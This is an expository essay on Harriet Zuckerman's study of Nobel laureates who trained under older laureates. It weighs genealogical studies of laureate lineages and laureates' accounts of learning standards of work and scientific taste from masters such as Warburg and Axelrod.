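# Apprenticeship among Nobel laureates and the transmission of scientific standards

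## Zuckerman's study and the argument drawn from it

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied the 92 scientists who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine up to 1972 for research done in the United States. Slightly more than half of them, 48, had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. When she interviewed laureates about those years, they spoke less of methods than of learning what good work looks like. The count and the interviews have given rise to the argument that people learn to do first-rate science by working beside someone who already does it.

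### From a dissertation on collaboration to *Scientific Elite*

Zuckerman took her doctorate at Columbia University in 1965 and taught there until the early 1990s. Her original subject was scientific collaboration, not apprenticeship. For her dissertation, she asked leading scientists how they worked with others. The guide to her archive, Columbia University's *Harriet Zuckerman papers* (2025), lists files from interviews in 1963 and 1964 with scientists including Linus Pauling, Isidor Rabi and Maria Goeppert Mayer. It also lists bibliographies of the laureates, a code for sorting their answers, and notes from 1964 on improving the interview, so she was evidently still revising her questions partway through. The sociologist Robert Merton, her colleague at Columbia and later her husband, recalled that she taped the interviews and that they ran for hours (Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science,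 II*, 1988).

Zuckerman interviewed 41 laureates. *Nobel Laureates in Science* (1967), her first article from the project, puts the number she could have interviewed at 55. A summary of the book, catalogued under Long and Zuckerman with a review in the journal *Contemporary Sociology*, gives 56 laureates living in the United States at the time. Either way, the response rate was about three quarters, which is very high for a graduate student writing to famous scientists she didn't know.

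The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a laureate of 1958, was among those who refused. Replying two days after the date of her request, Lederberg (1963) doubted that an interview was a good way to collect scientifically useful information and referred her to Eugene Garfield, the pioneer of citation indexing. Fourteen years later he read the book's manuscript and sent her seven pages of notes, *Further critical comment on Scientific elite*. In them, Lederberg (1977) called the rate of compliance astonishing and said he did not remember the 1963 exchange. He admired her preparation but thought she could have pressed the laureates harder once she had won their confidence. He also regretted that she had gone into the interviews thinking more about cooperation and conflict than about discovery. That last remark bears on everything the laureates told her about their masters, since she had designed the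 interviews for another purpose.

Alongside the interviews, Zuckerman gathered biographical data and publication records. She compared the laureates' publications with those of a matched sample of scientists who had not won, and found that laureates published more and collaborated more at every stage of their careers. The figure of 48 in 92 has no such comparison group, so it does not show how often equally accomplished scientists without a prize had trained under laureates.

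The laureates Zuckerman counted also differ somewhat from those she interviewed. She chose laureates for the count by where they had done their prizewinning research, and for the interviews by where they were living. Peter Debye and Albert Szent-Györgyi are on the archive's list of interviews but not among the 92, because they won for work done in Europe. The count runs to 1972, but the interview files date from 1963 and 1964, so they leave out later winners. The testimony about what masters taught therefore comes from fewer than half of the 92.

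Her rule about where the research took place matters because the United States took in so many refugees. According to a 1984 article in American Heritage, eight men in the first wave of émigrés from Nazi Europe, including Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, had won the prize before they arrived. A study of American residents would have included them, although they trained as scientists in Europe. Zuckerman's rule excludes them as cases, but an American who trained under Fermi still counts as having a laureate master.

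The project produced articles for a decade before the book appeared. *Nobel Laureates in Science* (1967) was limited to collaboration, authorship and productivity. *The Sociology of the Nobel Prizes*, published in Scientific American the same year, dealt with the prizewinners' "origins and their fate", which is closer to the question of who had trained them. In *Interviewing an Ultra-Elite*, Zuckerman (1972) described how she had conducted the interviews, using "ultra-elite" to mean the thin layer of people with the most influence, prestige and power in an institution. Merton had meanwhile used her material for a well-known article on how scientists give credit, and he later conceded that she should have been named as its co-author. *Scientific Elite* brought the work together in 1977 and became the version other scholars cite. By 2011 the *Index of Zuckerman HistCite Databases* held 509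 entries for the book and the papers citing it, compared with 150 for the 1967 article on collaboration.

### What the terms mean

In this literature, a master is the senior scientist under whom someone trained, and an apprentice is the person trained. For example, the Swedish biochemist Hugo Theorell was a master to Christian de Duve, a Belgian biochemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1974. A lineage is a chain of such pairs over two or more generations. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, de Duve traced his own lineage back to Otto Warburg, who taught Theorell, and said that Theorell also taught two other future laureates, Sune Bergström and Christian Anfinsen.

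"Laureate master" is a loose category that includes teachers who won the prize long after their students had left the laboratory. De Duve also counted Earl Sutherland among his mentors, and Sutherland won only in 1971, more than twenty years after the two had worked together. Other scientists never acquire a laureate master, however good their training. Merton noted in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that Zuckerman's laureates spoke with pride of having worked with Fermi, Niels Bohr, Otto Meyerhof or the chemist G. N. Lewis. Lewis never won the prize, and Merton lists him among the occupants of "the 41st chair", his phrase for scientists of prizewinning quality who never won it (the French Academy has only forty seats, and Descartes and Molière never got one). A laureate whose only distinguished teacher was Lewis is therefore not counted among the 48.

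The remaining terms describe what the apprentice gains. A technique is a procedure, an instrument skill or a body of facts that someone can name and teach separately, such as how to grow a mould on a controlled diet. Lederberg told Zuckerman that his main teacher had been Francis Ryan, but that much of the technical content Ryan taught him had come from Edward Tatum, who later shared the 1958 prize with Lederberg. Ryan was not a laureate, so a family tree that shows only laureates would leave out Lederberg's main teacher.

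Standards of work are a scientist's sense of what is good enough. Two students may run the same assay equally well, but one will write up the result after three runs agree, while the other will spend another month ruling out contamination. Scientific taste is judgement about which problems are important and solvable, and which solutions are good. A student who can purify any enzyme must still decide which one to spend the next two years on.

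Much of what follows depends on this distinction. A manual can describe a technique, and an examiner can check whether a student has learned it. Standards and taste show only in a person's decisions, often over years, and someone who has them may be unable to write them down.

### The argument in five premises

The 48 laureates establish something about careers. To get from there to a conclusion about how scientists should train, one needs a chain of further claims:

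1. Laureates are concentrated in lineages, more than the size and number of laureates' laboratories would lead anyone to expect.
2. What apprentices took away from their masters was chiefly standards of work and scientific taste.
3. Standards and taste pass by personal contact, and reading or coursework is a poor substitute.
4. Training explains the apprentices' success better than selection or sponsorship does.
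5. The standards that apprentices inherit are sound.

If all of this is true, an ambitious newcomer should work as closely as possible with someone who already does excellent work, and a field short of excellent work should create more opportunities to train this way. But parts of the argument could be false. If masters mostly recognise talent that is already there, a place in a laureate's laboratory is a good sign of ability but does little to produce it. If the training is effective but the standards are bad, close apprenticeship spreads mistakes more efficiently than a textbook would.

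Zuckerman did not make the argument in this neat form. *Scientific Elite* is about stratification, or how merit and privilege combine until a small group stands far above everyone else, and she found that laureates gained one advantage after another over their careers. Some of the best material against the fourth premise comes from her book.

Showing that laureates cluster in lineages requires a base rate. About half of the American laureates had laureate masters, but that would be unremarkable if laureates had trained half of all the serious contenders in those fields. The claim would fail if the concentration disappeared after accounting for the number of students laureates took on, the few universities where they worked, and the specialties that Nobel committees happened to favour. The apprentices who never won a prize matter too. When Zuckerman wrote that few young scientists in these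 laboratories had failed to become reasonably good ones, Lederberg asked whether she had any data on the washouts, and wondered whether he had had more than his share.

The claim about what passed from master to apprentice depends on the laureates' memories. They were describing their youth after being recognised as great scientists, and it is more flattering to have inherited good judgement than good equipment. Laboratory records or early papers would count against the claim if they showed that the decisive inheritance was a method, a strain or an instrument. So would reports of the same lessons, in the same words, from scientists with undistinguished teachers. Lederberg raised a further possibility, which involves neither techniques nor standards. He thought that learning to live as a scientist, with its irregular rewards and discouragements, and gaining some self-confidence were as important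 a part of what a master gives as anything to do with the work. He also asked whether the masters had come across as father figures.

Personal contact would be unnecessary if people regularly acquired demanding standards and good taste from papers, letters, and the comments of referees they never met. Showing this would require a sizeable group of scientists, rather than a handful of self-taught geniuses, who had little contact with any master but whose choice of problems and quality of evidence were as good as the apprentices'.

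A count of masters cannot show whether training caused the apprentices' success. Zuckerman described a two-sided selection in which able apprentices sought out able masters and masters chose among them. Bukodi et al. (2024), in *Social stratification in science*, use her name for it, "bilateral associative selection", and find the same process in two Cambridge cases. The other rival explanation is sponsorship, meaning the nominations, introductions and posts that a master can arrange. The Matthew effect, the tendency of scientists to give more credit to those who are already famous, strengthens this explanation. The premise would fail if equally promising students did equally well with and without a laureate master, or if the apprentices' lead appeared only where someone's recommendation could produce it. Writing about advantages in general, Lederberg argued to Zuckerman that her statistics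 could not show that one led to another unless she could rule out that both had come from the same source. The same objection applies to the 48, since early talent could account for both having a laureate master and winning a Nobel Prize.

The premise people most often leave unstated is that the inherited standards are sound, and they leave it out because the prize seems to guarantee it. Merton thought that prizes for dubious or inferior work were very rare, and that the serious errors were omissions. But a prize certifies a particular discovery, not the discoverer's whole outlook, and the scientists who nominate and judge may have learned their own standards in the same few laboratories. Counter-evidence would be lineages that taught their members to dismiss results that later proved correct, or to keep trusting a method after outsiders had shown its faults. Such cases should be easiest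 to find in fields where experiments give slow or ambiguous results, because a mistaken standard can survive there for a whole generation of students before anything contradicts it.

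## How concentrated laureates are in academic lineages

Zuckerman's figure of 48 in 92 uses a broad definition of "master" that includes more than doctoral supervisors. A narrower definition gives a much lower figure, while one that includes teachers of teachers back to the Renaissance puts nearly every laureate in a single academic family. So the first premise, that laureates concentrate in lineages, means little without a definition of which relationships count.

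Whether the physicist Max Born counts as one of Enrico Fermi's masters depends on the definition. Fermi trained in Italy and then travelled to Germany to study with Born. A definition as broad as Zuckerman's includes Born, but a count of doctoral supervisors excludes him. A count that requires the master to have won first also excludes him, because Fermi won in 1938 and Born in 1954.

This reversed order is common in economics. *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) lists eight economists who won after one of their own students had. Wassily Leontief won in 1973, three years after his student Paul Samuelson, and Robert Wilson won in 2020, after two of his students. The order hardly matters for a claim about training, since Leontief's teaching was the same either way. It matters more for a claim about sponsorship, because a master without a prize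 has less say in who gets the next one.

Shared prizes are another complication. Chemistry World reported that John Clarke won the 2025 physics prize with Michel Devoret and John Martinis, both of whom he had mentored. A genealogist would record two master–apprentice pairs, but all three won for the same work, on quantum tunnelling in objects large enough to handle. This is weaker evidence of inherited judgement than a student who independently makes a different discovery.

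### Counting doctoral supervisors only

Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis*, used the narrow definition. They took data from the Academic Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, and kept only the links between doctoral students and their advisers. They then kept the largest group of scientists connected by these links, which had 57,831 people, including 402 laureates, all but one of them in physics, chemistry or medicine.

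With non-laureates removed from the network, 260 laureates had no direct link to another laureate, and 142 were in 55 clusters of two to ten people.

Zuckerman's figure of 48 of 92 laureates (52 per cent) is higher than the 142 of 402 (35 per cent) in Chariker and colleagues' study, but this does not show that Zuckerman's laureates were unusually well connected, because the two studies counted different things. Zuckerman counted apprentices, whereas Chariker and colleagues counted anyone at either end of a link, so the 142 include laureates whose student won even if their own supervisor never did.

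Their figure implies a range that is easier to compare with Zuckerman's. Each of the 55 clusters contains at least one laureate who studied under another, so at least 55 laureates had a laureate supervisor. Each cluster also contains at least one laureate without a laureate supervisor, so the number cannot exceed 142 − 55 = 87. The share of laureates who had a laureate supervisor is therefore between 14 and 22 per cent, less than half of Zuckerman's figure.

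Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the definition, which excludes postdoctoral masters like Born. The populations also differ, because she studied American laureates up to 1972, while Chariker and colleagues included laureates from all over the world and from every decade since 1901. In the first decades, most laureates had studied under people too old to win the new prize. The records are also incomplete. When Chariker and colleagues rechecked the six largest clusters, they found that volunteers had added seven links since the team obtained its data. With later additions, the Cambridge cluster had 13 laureates over four generations, and the Columbia cluster had 10 over three.

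Even 55 would be a lot by chance alone. To check this, Chariker and colleagues kept every supervisor-student link and reassigned the 402 prizes at random among the 57,831 people. They did this 1,000 times, each time recounting everyone's laureate relatives and fitting the same statistical model. The model allowed for the size of each person's academic family, since someone with 500 academic relatives will have more laureates among them by luck than someone with five.

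The association between winning a prize and having laureate ancestors was as strong as in the real data in only three of the 1,000 random versions. The proportion was below one in 1,000 for laureate descendants, for laureate students and grandstudents, and for laureates within three steps in any direction. By a rough calculation that assumes everyone had exactly one recorded supervisor, assigning prizes at random would produce about three laureates with a laureate supervisor (402 × 402 ÷ 57,831), whereas the real number is at least 55.

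Laureates cluster in academic lineages more than they would if prizes were assigned at random, but random assignment is a weak comparison. It could give a prize to Michele Savonarola, a fifteenth-century physician, or to someone in a specialty that no Nobel committee has ever considered. Real prizes go to a small number of fields and universities, and people in the same department often share supervisors. A stricter test would shuffle prizes only among scientists of the same field, university and decade. Chariker and colleagues could not have run this test because the database had no dates except the years of the prizes. They have shown that the size of academic families does not explain the clustering, but field, period and institution might still explain a good part of it.

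The median laureate had no laureate ancestors along doctoral lines, the same as the median non-laureate. But within three steps in any direction, the median laureate had two academic relatives who were laureates, compared with none for the median non-laureate.

### Tol's single tree

In *The Nobel Family*, the economist Richard Tol (2023) used a much looser definition. He traced the academic ancestry of all 727 winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, using doctoral advisers for recent generations and other kinds of mentor for earlier ones. He too started from the Academic Tree, but filled its gaps from other genealogies, biographies, obituaries and theses, and sometimes by writing to people. He found that 696 of the 727 belong to one tree, which goes back 33 generations to Erasmus. The 31 outside it include Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, and Barry Marshall and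 Robin Warren, who showed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers.

In 2024, Nature published a similar count, 702 of 736. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, an essay defending the elite culture of science, Nature based its article on Tol's analysis. The newer figure therefore updates the older one with nine more laureates and does not independently support it.

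The number of direct links is more informative than the size of the tree. Tol counted 360 pairs in which professor and student both won. Some laureates had two laureate professors, so fewer than 360 of the 727 laureates, or less than half, had at least one. Tol reports that 255 of the 360 pairs were in the same discipline, but this leaves out the 42 economics pairs in his table. Including them gives 297, or about five pairs in six.

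The average laureate has 4.6 laureate ancestors, counting every generation. The average hides a very uneven distribution. The geneticist Craig Mello has 51. Lord Rayleigh, who won in 1904, has 228 laureate descendants, and his student J. J. Thomson has 227. Those are nearly the same people: Rayleigh's 228 are Thomson and Thomson's 227. An average of 4.6 for 727 laureates implies about 3,340 pairs of ancestor and descendant, and these two men account for roughly one in seven of them. (Tol also gives a total of 863 pairs of all distances, which does not fit with the average. One of the two figures must be counting something else.)

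The fields differ considerably:

| Field | Laureate ancestors (average) | Share of them from other fields | Laureate descendants (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 5.9 | 34% | 7.0 |
| Medicine | 4.9 | 59% | 2.6 |
| Physics | 4.7 | 21% | 6.2 |
| Economics | 1.0 | 6% | 0.8 |

Economics comes last partly because its prize dates only from 1969, so it has had fewer generations of laureates. More than half of the laureate ancestors of winners in medicine came from other fields, mostly chemistry and physics. But when Tol looked only at direct professors, he found that the professor was also from medicine in 91 of the 111 pairs where the student won in medicine. These laureates' own teachers mostly worked on similar problems, and the chemists and physicists tend to be further back in the lineage. If standards and taste pass by personal contact, the close links matter most, and an average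 over all generations mixes them with links that matter much less.

Tol also finds that the tree has become less concentrated over time. One of his measures, the number of laureate descendants per laureate, was bound to fall because the students of recent winners have had little time to win. The share of laureates with no laureate ancestor is better evidence. It has stayed roughly level since about 1950, even though the number of past laureates who could have been ancestors has grown every year. The share with neither a laureate professor nor a laureate fellow student has risen for about forty years, though some of those fellow students may still win.

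### Why a shared ancestor proves little

The most quoted result, that 96 per cent of laureates belong to one academic family, is the weakest evidence of concentration. It is partly a product of how Tol searched. He kept adding ancestors for each laureate until the line reached the main tree or he could find no connection, and nobody has searched as hard for the academic ancestors of ordinary chemists.

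Ordinary scientists are also closely related by academic lineage. In the unimproved database that Chariker and colleagues used, the largest connected group held 85 per cent of the laureates, but also 71 per cent of everyone in the database. Mathematicians, most of whom never won a prize, are similarly connected. *The role of mentorship in protege performance* (2010) found 90,211 of 114,666 mathematicians in one connected network. Gargiulo, Caen and colleagues (2016), in *The classical origin of modern mathematics*, divided a later version of the same genealogy, with some 186,500 people, into 84 families, and the largest 24 held 65 per cent of them.

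Small numbers show why this happens. Imagine an invented science with eight professors in each generation, each trained by one professor of the generation before. In every generation two professors train three successors each, two train one each, and four train nobody. Who is prolific is decided by drawing lots, and the teaching is useless: nobody learns anything from anyone. Call the founders A to H, and label each later professor by the founder at the head of the line. One possible run goes like this:

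| Generation | Founder of each professor's line |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F G H |
| 2 | A A A B B B C D |
| 3 | A A A A B B B C |
| 4 | A A A A A A A B |
| 5 | A A A A A A A A |

By the fifth generation, everyone descends from A. Other draws would take more or fewer generations and might favour another founder, but one founder's line would eventually be the only one left, because a line that dies out never comes back. If three of the last eight professors are then given prizes, again by lot, all three winners descend from A, even though A taught them nothing.

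Lines merge even faster when people have more than one parent. *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* (Matsen and Evans, 2008) starts from a result that Joseph Chang proved in 1999. In a well-mixed population of n people with two parents each, the most recent common ancestor of everyone lived about log₂ n generations ago, which is about 20 generations for a million people. The number of ancestors doubles with each step back, so after log₂ n steps it would equal the whole population and the family trees have to overlap. Academic trees don't fit the theorem exactly, since many students have only one recorded teacher. But there were few professors in the early generations, and some of them taught a great many students, so we should expect lines to merge somewhere in a tree 33 generations deep.

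Matsen and Evans also drew a family of four people per generation, over three generations, in which the only common ancestor of everybody alive has passed on no genes to them, because each descendant happened to inherit copies that came from someone else. Ancestors with more descendants do leave more gene copies on average, so a pedigree is some evidence of inheritance, but it cannot show that any given ancestor passed something on. Ideas spread differently from genes, but if anything they are easier to lose, because a student can reject what a teacher says.

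Tol finds that the nearest ancestor shared by 668 of the 727 laureates is Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor at Basel. According to Tol, Stupanus was best known for opposing empirical evidence in medicine and would be aghast at the research of most of his Nobel descendants. Since the laureates did experiments, standards of work cannot have come down that line intact.

In the network that Chariker and colleagues studied, academic descendants of the fifteenth-century physician Savonarola were slightly less likely than average to win a Nobel Prize. He has 13,620 descendants, of whom 73 won, or about 0.54 per cent. In the network as a whole, 402 of 57,831 people won, or 0.70 per cent.

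The trees also leave out people who clearly influenced their fields. Tol (2020), in *Rise of the Kniesians*, placed 82 of 87 economics laureates in one family, but could connect none of them to Adam Smith, Ricardo or Marx. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium*, traced the teachers of all 64 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Leibniz appears in 47 lineages and Newton in four. Both men invented calculus, but Newton trained few successors, and people learned from him by reading his work.

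Chuma and colleagues also found that 54 of the 64 lineages pass through the same five Islamic and Byzantine scholars, most of whom lived in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In an earlier version they called this very unlikely to arise by chance, but they rightly withdrew that claim because they had no model of what chance would produce. They concede that lines traced back through increasingly sparse records are bound to converge somewhere. They still think it significant that the lines converge on these particular scholars, since their data favour Europeans. That may be right, but the links differ in kind further back. A modern supervisor oversees a piece of original research, while a teacher in the medieval Islamic world might license a student to transmit one text, so a chain of twenty such links does not represent twenty apprenticeships of the kind Zuckerman's laureates described.

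### The apprentice's chances

Remote ancestors can therefore be set aside, which leaves direct masters. The figure usually given for them is the share of laureates who had a laureate master. An ambitious student would instead want to know the chance that a laureate's apprentice will win, which is a different number.

In another invented case, a field has 10,000 scientists. Twenty of them win the prize, and 10 of those 20 trained under a laureate. In the first version of this field, laureates run small laboratories and train 500 people in total, while in the second they run very large ones and train 5,000.

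| | Small laboratories | Large laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who trained under a laureate | 500 | 5,000 |
| Scientists who did not | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Laureates who had a laureate master | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Chance of winning after training under a laureate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of winning otherwise | about 0.1% | 0.2% |

In both versions, half of the laureates had a laureate master. Having one is associated with a nineteenfold advantage in the first version and no advantage in the second. Even in the first version, 98 per cent of laureates' apprentices never win.

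The apprentices' relative chance of winning is the ratio of laureates who had a laureate master to those who did not, multiplied by the ratio of all scientists without a laureate master to those with one. For Zuckerman's laureates, the first ratio is 48 ÷ 44, or about 1.1. If one in twenty comparable American scientists had trained under a laureate, the second ratio is 19 and the advantage is about twentyfold. If one in three had, the second ratio is 2 and the advantage is only about double. The share could be as high as one in three because "comparable" here means the serious contenders, many of whom came from the same few departments as the laureates. Zuckerman's count had no comparison group, so it cannot show which figure is closer.

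Chariker and colleagues come closest to filling this gap. Laureates in their network had a median of five students and grandstudents, while the median for everyone else was zero, so laureates had many more chances to produce a winner. The number of students predicted how many of them were laureates. Even after allowing for that number, laureates had more laureate students and grandstudents than other scientists did. This counts against the large-laboratory version of the invented field, in which the number of students explains everything, although the comparison group is still scientists in general, not serious contenders.

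Individual cases vary a lot around such a result. Robert B. Woodward, who won the chemistry prize in 1965, has 213 recorded students and grandstudents, one of whom is a laureate. Gilbert Stork, a Columbia chemist who never won, has 149, also including one laureate. Two cases don't establish a pattern for laureates in general, but on these counts, a student hoping to win a Nobel Prize would have had no reason to choose Woodward's laboratory over Stork's.

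### Lineages and research schools

In a lineage, only each master and the next apprentice need to have met, whereas a research school is a group of people in one place. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, reports that most historians use Gerald Geison's definition of a research school. It describes a small number of mature scientists who pursue "a reasonably coherent programme of research side-by-side with advanced students" in the same institution, in direct and continuous contact.

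The standard example of a research school is Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen in the 1840s, which the historian J. B. Morrell described in 1972 as a knowledge factory. Such a school needs patrons, a steady intake of students, reliable ways to publish, and a supply of problems that a student can solve in a limited time by known methods. One of those methods at Giessen was combustion analysis, which involves burning a compound to find out what it contains.

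Academic genealogies count a scientist as his teacher's descendant even if he later leaves the teacher's school. August Kekulé, who worked out the ring structure of benzene, began as Liebig's pupil. He turned down an assistantship with Liebig, learned from three other chemists, Dumas, Gerhardt and Williamson, and then said that he no longer belonged to any school. Tol lists Kekulé among the professors of Emil Fischer, who won the chemistry prize in 1902, so Fischer also counts as a descendant of the school Kekulé had deliberately left. Liebig has 53 laureate descendants in the network that Chariker and colleagues studied, and this count includes them whether or not they owed anything to his school at Giessen.

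A count of laureate masters can also miss a successful school. Arnold Sommerfeld taught the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Hans Bethe, who both won the prize, and has 11 laureate descendants in all, but the count leaves him out because, like G. N. Lewis, he never won it himself. A chain of supervisors also leaves out what students in a school learn from one another. Tol found 130 laureates who had laureate fellow students but no laureate professor, and some of them may have picked up their standards from those fellow students.

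For the argument about apprenticeship, the school is probably a better unit than the line of descent, because personal contact happens within schools. The clusters at Cambridge and Columbia also look more like schools that renewed themselves than like a succession of individual geniuses. But schools are harder to count because they have no clear boundaries. Servos points to a deeper gap in the research. Historians have noticed how often eminent scientists come out of the laboratories of other eminent scientists, and many have explained this by what passes from master to student at the bench, but they have been much slower to find out what the students were taught.

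## What apprentices said they learned: standards of work and taste in problems

Zuckerman asked laureates what they had gained from their masters. One who had worked under Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, told her he had learned a style of thinking and a way of working that got things done. He had certainly not gained specific knowledge, he said, because there were always people around who knew more than Lawrence did.

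Mitchell Wilson, a former physicist, described that way of working in *How Nobel Prizewinners Get That Way*, an article for The Atlantic. Lawrence worked round the clock and drove his many assistants to keep up with him. He once mistook a telephone repairman for an employee and fired him on the spot for moving too slowly. Everyone had to work for Lawrence or on his ideas. After he won the prize in 1939, he eased off so much that a newcomer, Emilio Segrè, said Lawrence left him strictly alone. An apprentice who arrived then would have had much less of Lawrence's method to learn.

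Merton generalised from the same interviews in his 1968 article, writing that great scientists pass on techniques, information and theory but, more importantly, convey the norms and values behind significant research. He also credited them with a "capacity for evoking excellence in others". One laureate described the surroundings they create as a "bright ambiance".

According to Merton, almost all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them, and they typically said they had acquired their sense of what was important during their training. He gives no count of the answers. He uses these remarks to explain why laureates' papers attract so much attention. He also reports that 34 of 55 American laureates had worked under an older laureate when they were young, as a rough measure of how many had trained in creative surroundings.

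### Four things an apprentice might learn

The laureates tended not to distinguish between standards, taste, style of thinking and self-confidence, but a student can gain one without the others. For example, a student may become a careful experimenter but spend a whole career on dull problems, or become confident but publish a lot of poor work.

Standards of work determine when a result is good enough to believe and publish, and apprentices often learn them by having their work criticised. The biologist Seymour Benzer said that Max Delbrück, one of the founders of molecular biology, had saved him from going "down the biochemical drain". Delbrück wrote to Benzer's wife to say that her husband should stop writing so many papers, and he did. Merton adds that laureates often scrapped papers they could easily have published. He cites a study in which physicists who published less than they might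 have, but had a considerable impact, won more awards than prolific ones. Delbrück's advice therefore probably helped Benzer's career as well as his science.

Taste is the ability to judge which problems are worth working on. One of Zuckerman's laureates said that his master, a leading chemist, had taught him to look for important things rather than spend time on endless detail or small gains in accuracy. Another had learned in a European laboratory that unimportant experiments are just as hard as important ones, and often harder.

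An apprentice can also learn taste by seeing which problems a master drops. Wilson reports that in the early 1930s Fermi told his old professor in Rome that the main outlines of atomic structure were clear, even if the details might take another fifty years. He and his young colleagues moved on to bombarding elements with neutrons. By 1938 he thought the outlines of that subject were clear too, and he planned to work on cosmic rays when he reached America. His juniors had seen him leave one field with decades of respectable work still to do and prepare to leave another. Moving on this way has risks. Just as Fermi was preparing to leave neutron research, other scientists discovered nuclear fission, which he had produced in his own experiments without recognising it.

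Some masters teach taste more deliberately. For *Legendary Labs*, Burke (2008) interviewed a dozen laboratory heads known as good mentors. Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher at MIT, talked research with his group over lunch at least twice a week. In a journal club on recent papers, he would ask whether a paper's question was interesting, and whether its authors had found something important or were "just filling holes in a brick wall". David Baltimore, a former president of Caltech, said a good question has to be bold enough to be interesting but still answerable by experiment. He thought people learn to find that balance only by trying some things that are too hard and others that are too dull. On this account, a master can correct a student's judgement case by case but cannot supply a rule. David Botstein, who had trained nearly 100 accomplished scientists, told Burke that he didn't know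 how he had done it.

A style of thinking is harder to separate from personality. It includes how someone approaches an unfamiliar subject and how quickly they turn a vague idea into an experiment. Marginal Revolution's *Apprentice to Genius* (2021) reprints extracts from the science writer Robert Kanigel's book of the same name, in which colleagues recall a scientist who would ask people to tell him what they knew about a subject. His questions could seem childishly naive until his listeners realised they should have asked them ten years earlier. People learn a style of thinking mainly by watching others, and they can learn from more than one person. In *Lunch at the Rockefeller Institute*, the biologist Gerald Edelman, a 1972 laureate, recalls eating lunch every day with scientists from all over the institute. He says that seeing how differently they thought perhaps influenced him more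 than any single mentor could have.

The laureate who had trained in Europe also said he had gained "real self-confidence" there. Merton suggests that a novice who watches an eminent scientist take on a hard problem, fail for a long time and then succeed learns that he can aim high himself and still cope. Confidence also makes it easier to wait for a good problem instead of settling for a safe one. One laureate recalled being offered a problem with no risk early in his career, which required only a chemical analysis by an established method. He chose instead a subject about which nothing was known, and made one of his main contributions there.

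Masters can build this confidence by expecting a lot of their students, as long as the students sometimes succeed. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Burke that he steered postdoctoral researchers away from work so impossible that they would pass no milestones and get no credit. But confidence is the hardest of the four to trace to a master. Merton thought it was partly inborn and came partly from training in a creative laboratory and partly from later success.

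### Krebs and Warburg

The biochemist Hans Krebs won the prize in 1953 for working out the cycle of reactions by which cells get energy from food. When students asked him how to become a Nobel laureate, he preferred to ask how a scientist achieves distinction, because there are too few prizes to go round and luck plays a part. Krebs (1967) answered that question mainly from his own experience in *Cómo se hace un Científico*, the Spanish translation of a talk that Nature had published. He had worked with Otto Warburg in Berlin between the ages of 25 and 29, and he was sure that without Warburg he would never have reached the standards that Nobel committees look for.

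Krebs was unusually specific about what he had learned from Warburg. He said Warburg's example had taught him how to ask the right kind of question and devise new tools for answering it. He had also learned to criticise himself ruthlessly, check facts with great care, and write clearly and briefly. Choosing questions is a matter of taste, while self-criticism and checking facts are standards of work. Devising tools is closer to technique, although inventing a method takes a different ability from knowing one.

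Krebs also explained that a master raises a student's standards because people judge themselves by comparison. A mediocre scientist will think himself excellent if his colleagues are weaker. Working among great scientists makes even an able one feel small, which Krebs found very useful. He thought humility was the most important quality in a scientist's attitude, because it leads to self-criticism and a continual effort to improve.

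Merton's laureates described nearly the opposite effect, saying they left their masters' laboratories more confident. The two accounts are compatible if a good apprentice becomes bolder in choosing problems and more doubtful about his own results, but a master could easily instil one without the other. Warburg had little humility himself, so Krebs cannot have learned modesty by imitating him and seems instead to have learned it from being near him. Contemporaries described Warburg as vindictive towards opponents and unwilling to accept criticism, and he later had a long dispute over photosynthesis with his former student Robert Emerson.

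Warburg in turn had learned from the chemist Emil Fischer, whom he met almost daily for three years from 1903. Krebs quotes Warburg as saying Fischer taught him that a scientist must have the courage to attack the great unsolved problems of his time, and that one can usually force a solution by doing innumerable experiments without much critical hesitation. This differs greatly from the ruthless self-criticism that Krebs learned from Warburg, though perhaps Warburg meant hesitation before an experiment and Krebs meant scrutiny afterwards. Further back in the same lineage, Kekulé said he had learned from Liebig, above all, to work hard, even at the risk of ruining his health, and claimed to have lived for years on three or four hours of sleep. Krebs thought that went much too far.

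Each generation credited its master with something different, so their testimony does not show a fixed set of standards passing from Liebig down to Krebs. All valued close contact with a first-rate scientist, and Krebs stressed that each master and student had done research together for years, when the student was already mature.

Krebs said that students learn as much from one another as from their professors, and that he had done so himself. Otto Meyerhof's laboratory was in the same building as Warburg's, and Krebs's contemporaries there included Severo Ochoa and Fritz Lipmann, who both became laureates. Weekly colloquia brought them together with Lise Meitner, Fritz Haber and others who worked a few hundred metres away. Krebs also quotes the French biologist Jacques Monod, who worked in Thomas Hunt Morgan's department at Caltech and found it a revelation to see a whole group of scientists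 exchanging daring speculations and tough criticism.

### From Brodie to Pert

Kanigel's *Apprentice to Genius* (1986) follows one lineage of American drug researchers through four generations. Bernard Brodie trained Julius Axelrod, who trained Solomon Snyder, who trained Candace Pert. Only Axelrod won a Nobel Prize, in 1970, so a count of laureates trained by laureates would include no one from this lineage.

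None of them had a conventional start. Lederberg (1987), in a review of *Apprentice to Genius*, notes that Brodie had dropped out of high school and been a gambler and a boxer before he discovered science. Axelrod took his doctorate at 43. In *An Unexpected Life in Research* (1988), he writes that successful scientists usually gain recognition young, after training at the best schools and in prestigious laboratories, and that none of this had happened to him. Snyder had planned to practise psychiatry, and Pert's first ambitions were in English literature. In *A Life of Neurotransmitters* (2017), Snyder describes his two years with Axelrod as "transformative" and as all the research training he ever had.

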